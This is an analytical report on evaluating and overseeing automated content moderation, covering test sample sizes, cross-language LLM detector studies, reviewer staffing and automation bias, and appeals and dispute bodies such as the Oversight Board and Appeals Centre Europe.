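Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of real cases. The chance that it catches all *n* cases in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a perfect score rules out a miss rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Real cases in the test, none missed | Highest miss rate the result leaves open |
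|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 92 | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 real cases with no misses. If the system misses one, the test needs about 470 cases, and if it misses two, about 630. A perfect score on English threats is weak evidence of accuracy on Arabic threats or English suicide notes, so each category needs its own test in each language. For three categories in ten languages, that means about 9,000 cases, assuming no misses.

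The test can also fail good systems. A detector that misses only 0.5% of cases has a 22% chance of getting through 300 of them without a miss. Current systems miss far more than that on difficult material, so a more realistic aim is to measure the miss rate and compare it with that of the present arrangement. Measuring a rate of around 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 cases for each category and language.

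Testing for false alarms takes a much larger sample, but the test is easier to run. To show that a detector flags fewer than one in 100,000 innocent messages, the company must run it on about 300,000 innocent messages without a false flag. The company can take these from ordinary traffic, and people have to check only the few messages that the detector flags.

Comparing error rates across languages requires even larger tests. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) calculated that if the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to reliably detect a language whose error rate is ten points higher. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 cases per language. With only 100 cases in each of ten languages, the best and worst results will differ by about nine points on average even if the true error rate is the same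 in every language, so an approver can't tell whether a gap of that size is due to chance.

### Scarce cases and invented ones

If one message in 100,000 signals real danger, a random sample must contain about 30 million messages to yield 300 cases. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 83,000 hours, and the work would have to be repeated for each additional language. Companies can find cases much faster among user reports and earlier flags, but this leaves out cases that nobody reported or flagged, which makes a new detector look better than it is.

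Specialist collections are small too. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) contains 24,051 examples in standard Arabic and five dialects, but only 92 are harmful Algerian examples about hurting others. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models on recorded calls, 18 of which were high-risk. A model working on English translations found 16 of the 18, while one working on the original Arabic found 12 and raised half as many false alarms. With so few high-risk calls, the difference in how many each model found could easily be chance.

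Testing a system on examples translated from English shows how it handles translated text rather than posts originally written in the target language. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, translated posts about depression and suicidal thoughts into English and back, and models generally did worse on the translated versions than on the originals. For Spanish posts about suicide, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

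Testers can also invent examples to find faults. For example, they can write two posts that differ only in whether the caption condemns an attack or celebrates it, and check whether the system treats them differently. If the system misses a plainly worded invented threat, it will probably miss real ones like it. Inventing examples also avoids using people's worst moments as test material.

Invented test cases can't show how often the system will miss real ones, because writers include only the kinds of danger they can imagine. Three hundred rewordings of ten ideas are closer to ten cases than to 300. Developers also tend to leave out the borderline cases that cause most of the trouble. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found that the top systems detected 93–96% of harmful requests to AI models, but it excluded borderline content by design, and some of its examples were synthetic.

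Testing only on invented cases can even lead a company to choose the wrong setup. Krishnan and colleagues also tested models on 405 short statements that clinicians had invented. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned step by step, its accuracy on these statements rose from 72% to 77%. On the real Reddit posts, the same technique cut its accuracy from 59% to 45%.

### What recent studies found

The best models find nearly as much violent material as people do. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos, 500 of which tested the category of death, injury and military conflict. In that category, the reviewers' recall was 96%, while the models' ranged from 64% for GPT-4o to 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models were noticeably weaker on videos that weren't in English. The researchers work for a company that helps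 advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, so the task was to recognise a subject, not to decide whether a video was propaganda or evidence.

Ordinary posts are harder, mainly because so few of them break a rule. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to a range of models and tested them on 4,000 posts, including the random posts described earlier. On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct. Both figures are based on fewer than 30 violations. In another set, chosen to resemble posts that Bluesky had already labelled, about 35% of posts broke the rules and 80% of the same model's flags were correct. An approver should therefore ask what share of the test set broke the rules before relying on a figure for precision, the share of flags that are correct.

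A model sold as a safety tool may catch fewer violations than a general model. In Waibl and colleagues' clear-cut examples, specialised detectors found about as much harmful content as general LLMs. But among posts that Bluesky had labelled, Llama Guard 4 caught only 61% of the violations, even with Bluesky's policy in its instructions, while a related general model caught 96%.

Models can also misread extremists' coded language. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven open models could tell which words belonged to the private language of two groups, a white supremacist forum and a forum for incels, a misogynistic online movement. The best F1 scores were 0.64 for the white supremacist forum and 0.80 for the incel forum. One model took a coded reference to suicide to mean forming romantic relationships, and a phrase for committing mass murder to mean extreme emotional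 distress. For the incel forum, the share of words that a model defined correctly rose from 45% to 90% when it saw ten posts that used the word. Newer models surely know more of this slang, but it changes quickly, so the test needs fresh words.

The largest differences are between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on hateful statements that contained no slurs or insults and on harmless posts that resembled hate speech. The table shows results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model that checks requests to chatbots.

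| Language | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% |
| German | 31% | 16% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% |

The system wrongly flagged the smallest share of posts in Hindi, but it also missed the largest share of hateful ones. The smaller version of the model missed more hateful posts in English than the larger one did (15%) but fewer in Arabic (50%), so a model that does better in English can do worse in another language. These systems weren't built to moderate hate speech, and two of the three researchers work for a company in the field, but the differences are too large for an approver to accept an English test as evidence for Arabic.

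A detector's performance can also vary by dialect. Zaghouani and colleagues' best detector, trained on their own data, had F1 scores of at least 0.95 for standard Arabic and four dialects but only 0.85 for Moroccan. None of these studies tested a new model on a live platform, so even good results justify only the next stage of testing.

### Live trials and the way back

Shadow running shows how a new system handles current slang, jokes and news. The company can compare the system's flags with cases that users reported independently. If users reported 100 real cases and the system flagged 80 of them without seeing the reports, its recall for reported cases is about 80%. Recall is probably lower for people whose posts nobody reports, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of posts the system didn't flag.

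Shadow running needs an exception for emergencies. If the new system flags someone who seems to be in immediate danger, the company should show the message to a reviewer, who can arrange help, instead of only logging the flag. It should still hold back the automatic action.

Engineers often start a release with 1% of traffic. That limits the damage from false alarms, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the system misses a rare danger. On a service with a million messages a day, 1% is 10,000 messages. If one message in 100,000 is a real case, the trial will include one every ten days and take more than eight years to collect 300. It is better to restrict the system's actions. The system can check all the traffic, but at first only show support messages or send posts to reviewers.

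The company should write its stopping rules before it sees the results, while nobody has a launch to defend. Suppose it accepts one wrongful ban in every 1,000 bans, and reviewers check the first 500. A system that met this limit would have only about a 1.4% chance of producing three or more wrongful bans in that group, so a third should end the trial. A single case of irreversible harm, such as a needless police raid, should be enough to pause it.

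The tests have to continue after launch, particularly if the company rents its model. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked commercial AI systems to repeat the same encyclopedia text on 421 topics every two weeks. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more of the text related to Israel, a change the researchers could find only because they kept repeating the test. Refusing to repeat a text is different from moderating a post, but a platform's results could shift in the same way without its staff changing anything. Running a fixed set of test cases every week would give early warning, as long as nobody trains the model on them.

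Until the trial has met its targets, the approver should make the company keep the old system and enough trained staff to go back to it. A company that has dismissed half its reviewers can't reverse the change just by restoring the old software.

### Reviewer capacity

The number of flags determines how many reviewers a system needs. If a detector raises 10,000 flags a day and each takes five minutes to review, the work comes to about 833 hours a day, or about 119 reviewers on seven-hour shifts. The company must employ about 167 reviewers to cover those shifts seven days a week if each works five days, before allowing for holidays and illness.

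If it puts only 100 people on duty, they can review 8,400 flags a day and leave 1,600 unread. When reviewers take flags in order of arrival, the delay grows like this:

| Time since launch | Unread flags | Wait for a new flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,600 | About 5 hours |
| 1 week | 11,200 | 1.3 days |
| 30 days | 48,000 | 5.7 days |
| 90 days | 144,000 | 17 days |

After three months, the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews every flag, but a suicidal user may wait 17 days for that review. Reviewing the most urgent flags first protects the people the software ranks correctly and makes everyone else wait longer.

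A team that can only just keep up isn't safe either. A team of 125 people can review 10,500 flags a day. If an attack in the news produces 20,000 flags in a day, 9,500 will still be unread that night. While also handling new flags, the team can clear only 500 flags a day from the backlog, so it needs 19 days to catch up.

Managers can also end the backlog by cutting each review from five minutes to four. The same 100 people can handle 10,500 flags that way, but they have less time to read the thread and look at the account. The approval should therefore set a minimum review time for difficult cases as well as a maximum wait, and specify which milder automatic action the company will use if it can't meet both.

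A better detector is often the cheapest remedy. If fewer false alarms reduced 10,000 flags to 100, the work would fall to about eight hours a day, little more than one person's shift. But the detector must still find the same dangerous messages, so the company should repeat the test for misses before it cuts staff.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Having enough reviewers doesn't ensure that they correct the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argued that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. In Green's view, the policies then make faulty systems seem safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The same requirement makes sense for a platform whose main safeguard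 is human review.

Experiments partly support Green. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, about emissions figures in company reports. Some of the suggestions were wrong. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for good work made no consistent difference.

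Many moderation tools could easily create the same problem. If a reviewer can confirm a ban with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the design favours agreeing with the software. Confirming and rejecting should take the same effort, even if reviewers have to give a short reason each time.

The evidence on whether people rely too much on automated advice is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which they did and four in which they didn't, all four involving experts doing tasks that fitted their own work. AI advice can also correct people's biases. In *Power Echoes* (2026), an experiment in which 50 people judged conflicts between a powerful party and a weaker one, AI suggestions reduced or removed five biases but introduced one and strengthened another.

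Professional moderators are experts doing their own job, so they may do better than paid volunteers reading emissions tables. But they often work under time pressure, which encourages shortcuts. The kind of mistake they make probably depends on the software's precision, because reviewers get used to confirming flags when nearly all are right and dismissing them when nearly all are wrong. Krishnan and colleagues warn of the second habit, alarm fatigue, in suicide detection. Telling reviewers about these habits is unlikely to be enough. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers "remain aware" of over-reliance, wording that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls vague.

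Blind second review is a more practical safeguard. A second person judges the case without seeing the software's score or the first reviewer's answer. If each reviewer wrongly upholds 10% of mistaken flags, both will uphold about 1%, or somewhat more if they misread the same ambiguous messages. Reviewing 5% of 10,000 daily flags this way would take about 42 hours a day, or six people. The company should spend that time on account bans and referrals, along with a small random sample of everything else.

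Planted test cases show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The company mixes old cases with known answers into the queue, including mistaken flags that reviewers should reject and real emergencies they should escalate. Someone who reviews 84 flags a day, 2% of them planted, will see about 34 planted cases in a month of 20 working days. That's too few to rank individuals fairly, but 100 reviewers will see about 3,400, enough to reveal a category that reviewers handle poorly or a shift whose reviewers are exhausted. The tool must stop a planted case before anyone contacts a real family or the police.

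### When software makes fewer mistakes than people

Human reviewers also make many mistakes, so a company may argue that software only needs to do better than they do. That standard is reasonable if the comparison is fair. A system that finds more suicidal people than trained reviewers do, with no more false alarms, could save people who would die under a rule requiring human judgment.

But how well software compares with people depends on who the people are. Sabadin and colleagues compared their systems with native speakers who had labelled the same material. In French, three of the systems did about as well as the speakers or better, but the speakers had set a low standard by calling 55% of the harmless look-alike posts hateful. A specialist with five minutes and the whole conversation is much harder to match than a tired contractor with 20 seconds and one sentence. The company should compare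 its software with the reviewers it could reasonably employ, as well as with the rushed reviewers it already has.

The comparison should also report misses and false alarms separately. In Levi and colleagues' test on violent videos, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed only slightly more than the professional reviewers did, but 14% of its flags were wrong, compared with 2% of theirs. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing which videos to review, especially as the model cost $56 for the whole test and the people cost $974, but it would be too high for banning accounts. The human figures may also overstate the reviewers' accuracy, since they came from a senior colleague who checked a sample of their work.

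The choice of cases can change the answer again. Meta reports a lower average error rate, but the improvement may come entirely from scams and insults. Even a test on the right category can produce an impressive result by chance if it is small. Suppose reviewers miss 30 of 300 suicidal posts and the software misses 24. The company could announce 20% fewer misses. If ten of the missed posts were the same, reviewers alone missed 20 and the software alone missed 14. Two equally accurate judges would differ by at least that much about four times in ten.

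Software also repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do. A reviewer who doesn't know a Moroccan expression for despair may have a colleague who does, but if the only model in use doesn't recognize it, everyone who writes that way goes unnoticed until someone updates the model.

The comparison with human reviewers must also include delay. A reviewer who judges 95% of messages correctly but takes 17 days to reach them does little to prevent suicide, and software that is right less often but responds in seconds may help more people. This is a reason to automate support messages, but not police referrals.

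## Appeals, outside review and public reporting

Even careful testing can't prevent every mistake, so a company also needs ways to find and correct mistakes after launch and to make up for the harm they cause.

| What the company should provide | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A named owner for each system | Someone has to act when a warning arrives |
| Reasons that state the rule, the content and any use of software | The user can answer the accusation |
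| An appeal to a person who did not make the decision | Someone can consider facts the software never saw |
| Records of each decision | Others can work out how a mistake happened |
| Access for outside auditors | People with no stake in the system can check the records |
| Error rates for each kind of content | The public can see whether decisions about suicide are worse than those about spam |
| Remedies | The user gets back a post, an account or a clean record |

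The records should include the surrounding messages, the policy text, the model version, the score, the threshold and any reviewer's reasons. If an LLM made the decision, the company has to save its original answer, because the model may have changed or may answer differently when asked again. These records are sensitive, as the leak of students' screenshots in Vancouver showed, so the company should limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them.

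### One cartoon and 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that redrew the national police crest as three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software deleted it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of hashes for criminal organizations. The software was removing every copy it found.

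The case went to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations don't. Its decision, *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), describes several safeguards that failed. Meta said two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. BSR also recommended a second approval for GIFCT's database, but this case shows that it doesn't stop every mistake. Meta also got the user's appeal wrong, upholding the removal on the new ground that the post incited violence.

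Of 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, 210 succeeded, but the entry stayed in the bank, so the software could go on deleting other copies. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had removed the entry. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the staff who were able to judge the image. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank, restored the remaining copies and cancelled the users' penalties only after the Board chose the case.

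Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals. If about 3% of affected users appealed, which was roughly the rate on YouTube in spring 2020, 215 appeals would mean about 7,200 removals.

A successful appeal should therefore restore the post and start a check of whatever caused the removal, whether a hash, a threshold or a badly worded policy. The Board recommended such checks for entries with many successful appeals, along with time limits and published error rates. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (updated in 2023), Meta said it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a few successful appeals so that staff can review it again. Some teams already removed heavily appealed entries within 48 hours.

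Meta could, for example, pause an entry if at least five of the first ten appeals succeed. If reviewers wrongly granted 5% of appeals against correct entries, and each error was independent, a correct entry would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being paused. If users appealed 3% of removals, this rule would have stopped the cartoon's removal after about 330 copies. For an execution video, Meta could send matches to reviewers during the pause instead of letting them through.

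The rule needs a lower trigger for rare footage. Perhaps only three people will ever upload a witness's recording of an airstrike, so it would never receive ten appeals. For severe content, one successful appeal should be enough to start a check. If the entry came from a shared database, the correction also has to reach every other company that uses the database. CDT (2022) noted that it was unclear whether Meta's bank included GIFCT's hashes.

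Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could confuse people, though it could have published them with an explanation. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the terrorism bank has a higher error rate than the nudity bank. In 2022 the Board found that Meta wasn't measuring error rates for each policy.

### Threats against a journalist

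The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) was its first decision on whether Meta had been right to disable an account permanently. Meta had disabled the Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers, in 2025. Two of its posts showed a woman journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third called her a whore. She told the Board that the account holder had a history of violence and had stalked her offline.

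The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta. After her first complaint, staff removed the harassing insult and gave the account a strike, but the death threats in the bullseye posts stayed online. Staff acted on those posts only after a second complaint.

The Board upheld the ban because it found the threats credible and saw no sign that they were figurative. One post also compared politicians to autocrats, but its threat was unrelated to that opinion. The account holder had ignored many warnings, including ten restrictions on the account. Those restrictions only blocked live broadcasts, a measure that does little to stop threats in ordinary posts. The Board wanted penalties between a broadcast restriction and a permanent ban, such as a period in which the user can read but not post.

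The Board faulted Meta for leaving the journalist exposed for a long time and for acting only because she had contacts inside the company. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. The Board also thought the delay was unfair to the account holder, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had responded sooner.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations. Companies should tell banned users what part automation played in the decision and let them explain in writing why the ban is wrong. An appeal is not effective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process again. The Board accepted that AI could improve reviews, but said companies should prioritize human review "in edge cases", especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

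Yadav found that a model can be most confident about remarks that divide people, so those remarks may not reach a human if only edge cases are reviewed. It would be safer to have a human decide every appeal against a ban for a single violation, however confident the model is.

The person who reports a post can also get no human review. In September 2026 the Board criticised Meta over a video that used AI to ridicule a volunteer who taught people about menstrual health. According to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, Meta automatically closed a report about the video and the appeal that followed. Meta removed the video as bullying only after the Board got involved.

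The Board also proposed that platforms share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. This could protect people whose attackers move between services, as the journalist's did. But a mistaken warning would spread from one company to the next, as a wrong hash does, so the companies would need a way to withdraw it everywhere.

Outside review of this kind is too slow to protect someone in danger. According to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the five posts appeared between December 2024 and July 2025. The Board took the case in January 2026 and published its decision in June, more than ten months after the last post.

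### Bans for the gravest offences

More than 750 people and groups sent the Board usable comments on the case. Many were users who said Meta had permanently disabled their accounts for child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. The process appears to be similar for accusations of terrorism or violence, with one alleged violation leading straight to a permanent ban.

Some commenters said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, which suggests that nobody read them. Others could neither appeal nor download their own content. A few opened new accounts to pay for Meta's support service, and some lost those too, because Meta doesn't allow banned users to return. Commenters described damage to their friendships, businesses and mental health.

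The Board called many of these accounts anecdotal. People who feel wronged are the most likely to comment, and some of them may have broken the rule. The comments still show a serious weakness in the appeals process, but not how many bans were wrong.

These users had few other options. The Board's rules don't let it accept their appeals over disabled accounts, and it heard the journalist's case only because Meta referred it. In the EU, users have a legal right to a complaint process supervised by qualified staff, and can then go to an independent dispute body. But one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, can't take cases about child sexual abuse material, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its representative confirmed to Gazeta Prawna, in *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*, that this applies even if the platform banned an innocent person by mistake.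 These users would then have to go to court, which is slow and expensive.

People facing the most damaging accusation therefore have some of the weakest remedies. Companies have good reason not to send abuse images to an outside body, but a specially authorised reviewer could examine them where the company stores them. The same arrangement would suit terrorist content, since Meta reserves the right to refuse some appeals about it on safety grounds.

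The number of bans is also hard to find. The Board once recommended that Facebook publish its account restrictions by reason, region and country. Meta agreed to do only part of this but now considers the recommendation complete, citing reports that cover EU countries. In its 2026 principles, the Board calls for more, including separate totals for accounts banned after one violation and for banned accounts that the company also referred to the police.

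### Results from Europe's dispute bodies

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users challenge. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the EU's complaint rules took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counted 45.3 million decided complaints for the second half of 2025, with a reversal rate of 39%. A few companies account for most of those complaints, and the figures are self-reported.

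Users who lose an appeal can go to a dispute body. Hughes (2026) counts nine of these bodies in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which checks whether a platform followed its own rules. The table shows the centre's results from April 2025 to March 2026 for cases where the platform's decision concerned a post and the centre could review the content.

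| Subject of the dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: dangerous organisations and individuals | 36 | 61% |
| Removal: violence and crime | 20 | 60% |
| Removal: suicide and self-harm | 18 | 56% |
| Removal: harassment and bullying | 40 | 43% |
| Left up: violence and crime | 183 | 75% |
| Left up: dangerous organisations and individuals | 21 | 43% |
| Left up: harassment and bullying | 79 | 37% |

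With only 18 cases, the underlying rate for suicide removals could be from about 31% to 78%, so the removal figures don't show that platforms judge severe content less accurately than harassment. For posts left up, platforms were wrong in 75% of disputes about violence and 37% of those about harassment, a gap much too large to be chance. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary decisions, because users and campaign groups choose what to dispute, but the gap is a good reason to check how platforms handle reports of violence.

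Dispute bodies can also find recurring errors. A Slovak group, digiQ, sent the centre posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others. The centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review. Most of the posts were in Slovak and had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed. Hughes argues that the centre's non-binding decisions are still valuable because they reveal such patterns.

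The main obstacle is that platforms often don't hand over the content. The centre then makes a "default decision" in the user's favour without seeing the post. It did this in 72% of its decisions, including nearly all of those about suspended accounts. By the end of March, it had reviewed content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes.

The newest figures run to September 2026 and overlap with the earlier ones by six months. According to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*, the centre disagreed with the platforms in 74% of nearly 5,000 reviewed cases, up from 59%. Part of the rise comes from about 1,000 disputes over scams, where it disagreed 86% of the time. It made another 10,000 decisions without seeing the disputed content. Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the centre requested. Platforms had begun to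 share more content from suspended accounts, enough for nearly 100 decisions in September, up from around ten in May.

A user who wins a dispute may still see no change, because platforms don't always carry out the centre's decisions. RTÉ reported in October 2025 that Meta had implemented about half of them in cases where it replied. The centre made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Its decisions took 65 days on average, which may be acceptable for restoring a war archive but is too slow to help someone facing a threat.

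### Holding language models to account

The Santa Clara Principles, voluntary standards for moderation, say that companies should automate removals and suspensions only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. They don't give a number, but under the cost rule a ban should require far more confidence than a warning label.

In July 2026 EFF used the principles to argue that accountability must keep pace with automation. According to leaked Meta documents it cites, software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time", which presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong. The figure predates today's LLMs, but EFF reports that researchers in the region still see too many removals and that ways to get a remedy have "all but collapsed".

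On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened research into how companies can use LLMs for moderation and still respect human rights. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for evidence on how LLMs compare with older systems, when to send cases to people, how appeals should work and how to test and audit the models. CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors antisemitism, warns in its reply about coded language, such as a juice box emoji that stands for Jews. By early December the Board had not published its principles, although Meta's switch to LLMs was already well under way.

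The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, which few outsiders have had. That access is confidential, though, and Meta stopped the Board from publishing a key number in the cartoon case. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), argue that AI companies need overseers who can make binding decisions, apply standards the company can't change for convenience and publish their reasons. They are recommending the model their own Board follows, but the requirements are sound. A similar panel could examine a sample of OpenAI's decisions about whether to refer cases to the police, including decisions not to.

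### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Even a perfect appeals system would mainly reveal mistakes that users can see and contest. Several of the worst mistakes in moderating severe content are invisible to the people they harm or leave them unable to complain.

| Mistake | Why there are few appeals | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses someone in danger | Nobody knows that it checked the message | Sample unflagged messages and trace known cases back |
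| Police visit someone who was in no danger | The person may not know who made the referral | Ask police and the person what happened |
| A platform deletes evidence | The uploader may be dead, in prison or afraid | Have regional experts check samples of removed footage |

Sampling messages that scored just below the threshold for a flag is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it reveals very little about messages that the model wrongly scored far below it. Suppose a service has 30 million unflagged messages in a month, of which 100,000 scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and find four from people in real danger, which suggests about 200 missed cases in that group. They also read 2,000 of the remaining 29.9 million and find none. By the calculation used for test sets, the rate there could still be as high as 0.15%, which would mean almost 45,000 missed cases.

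To find messages the software missed, the company can have a different model choose low-scoring messages for people to read. It can also start from cases that became known in other ways. If families and coroners identified 40 people who had posted about suicide before they died, and the software had flagged 26 of them, its recall for that group would be 65%. The company would need the families' consent and strict privacy rules, but it would learn how often the software had missed people in that group, which it couldn't learn from appeals.

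Public complaints can also help reveal moderation errors. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts and selected about 575,000 as describing harms or fears related to AI. In a small check, roughly 30% of the selected posts were off topic. A similar search could find people describing an unexpected police visit. The study's filter excluded general complaints about account access, so a search for wrongful bans would need a different filter. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American.

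To limit the loss of footage, platforms could let researchers who know the region and language check a random sample of removals before the files are deleted. Comparing removals with independent archives such as Mnemonic's would add cases whose files the platform no longer has. When either check finds a wrongful removal, the platform should respond as it would to a successful appeal, by recovering the video and correcting the entry or model that removed it.

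Police referrals are few enough for a company to follow up every one. It could ask officers to report whether they found someone in danger, whether the person needed other help and whether the visit caused harm. The company should chase missing replies. If it makes 200 referrals and gets 100 replies, 60 of which confirm a danger, the share of all 200 that involved real danger could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

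Officers may also consider a visit harmless when the person they visited does not. An independent organisation could contact that person a few weeks later and, with their consent, ask what happened and whether they got help. The company would first have to tell the person about the referral, unless doing so would put someone at risk. It should also correct any false information it gave the police and ask them to update their records. OpenAI could include the combined results in the safety reports it has promised, along with the number of cases in which it never learned the outcome.
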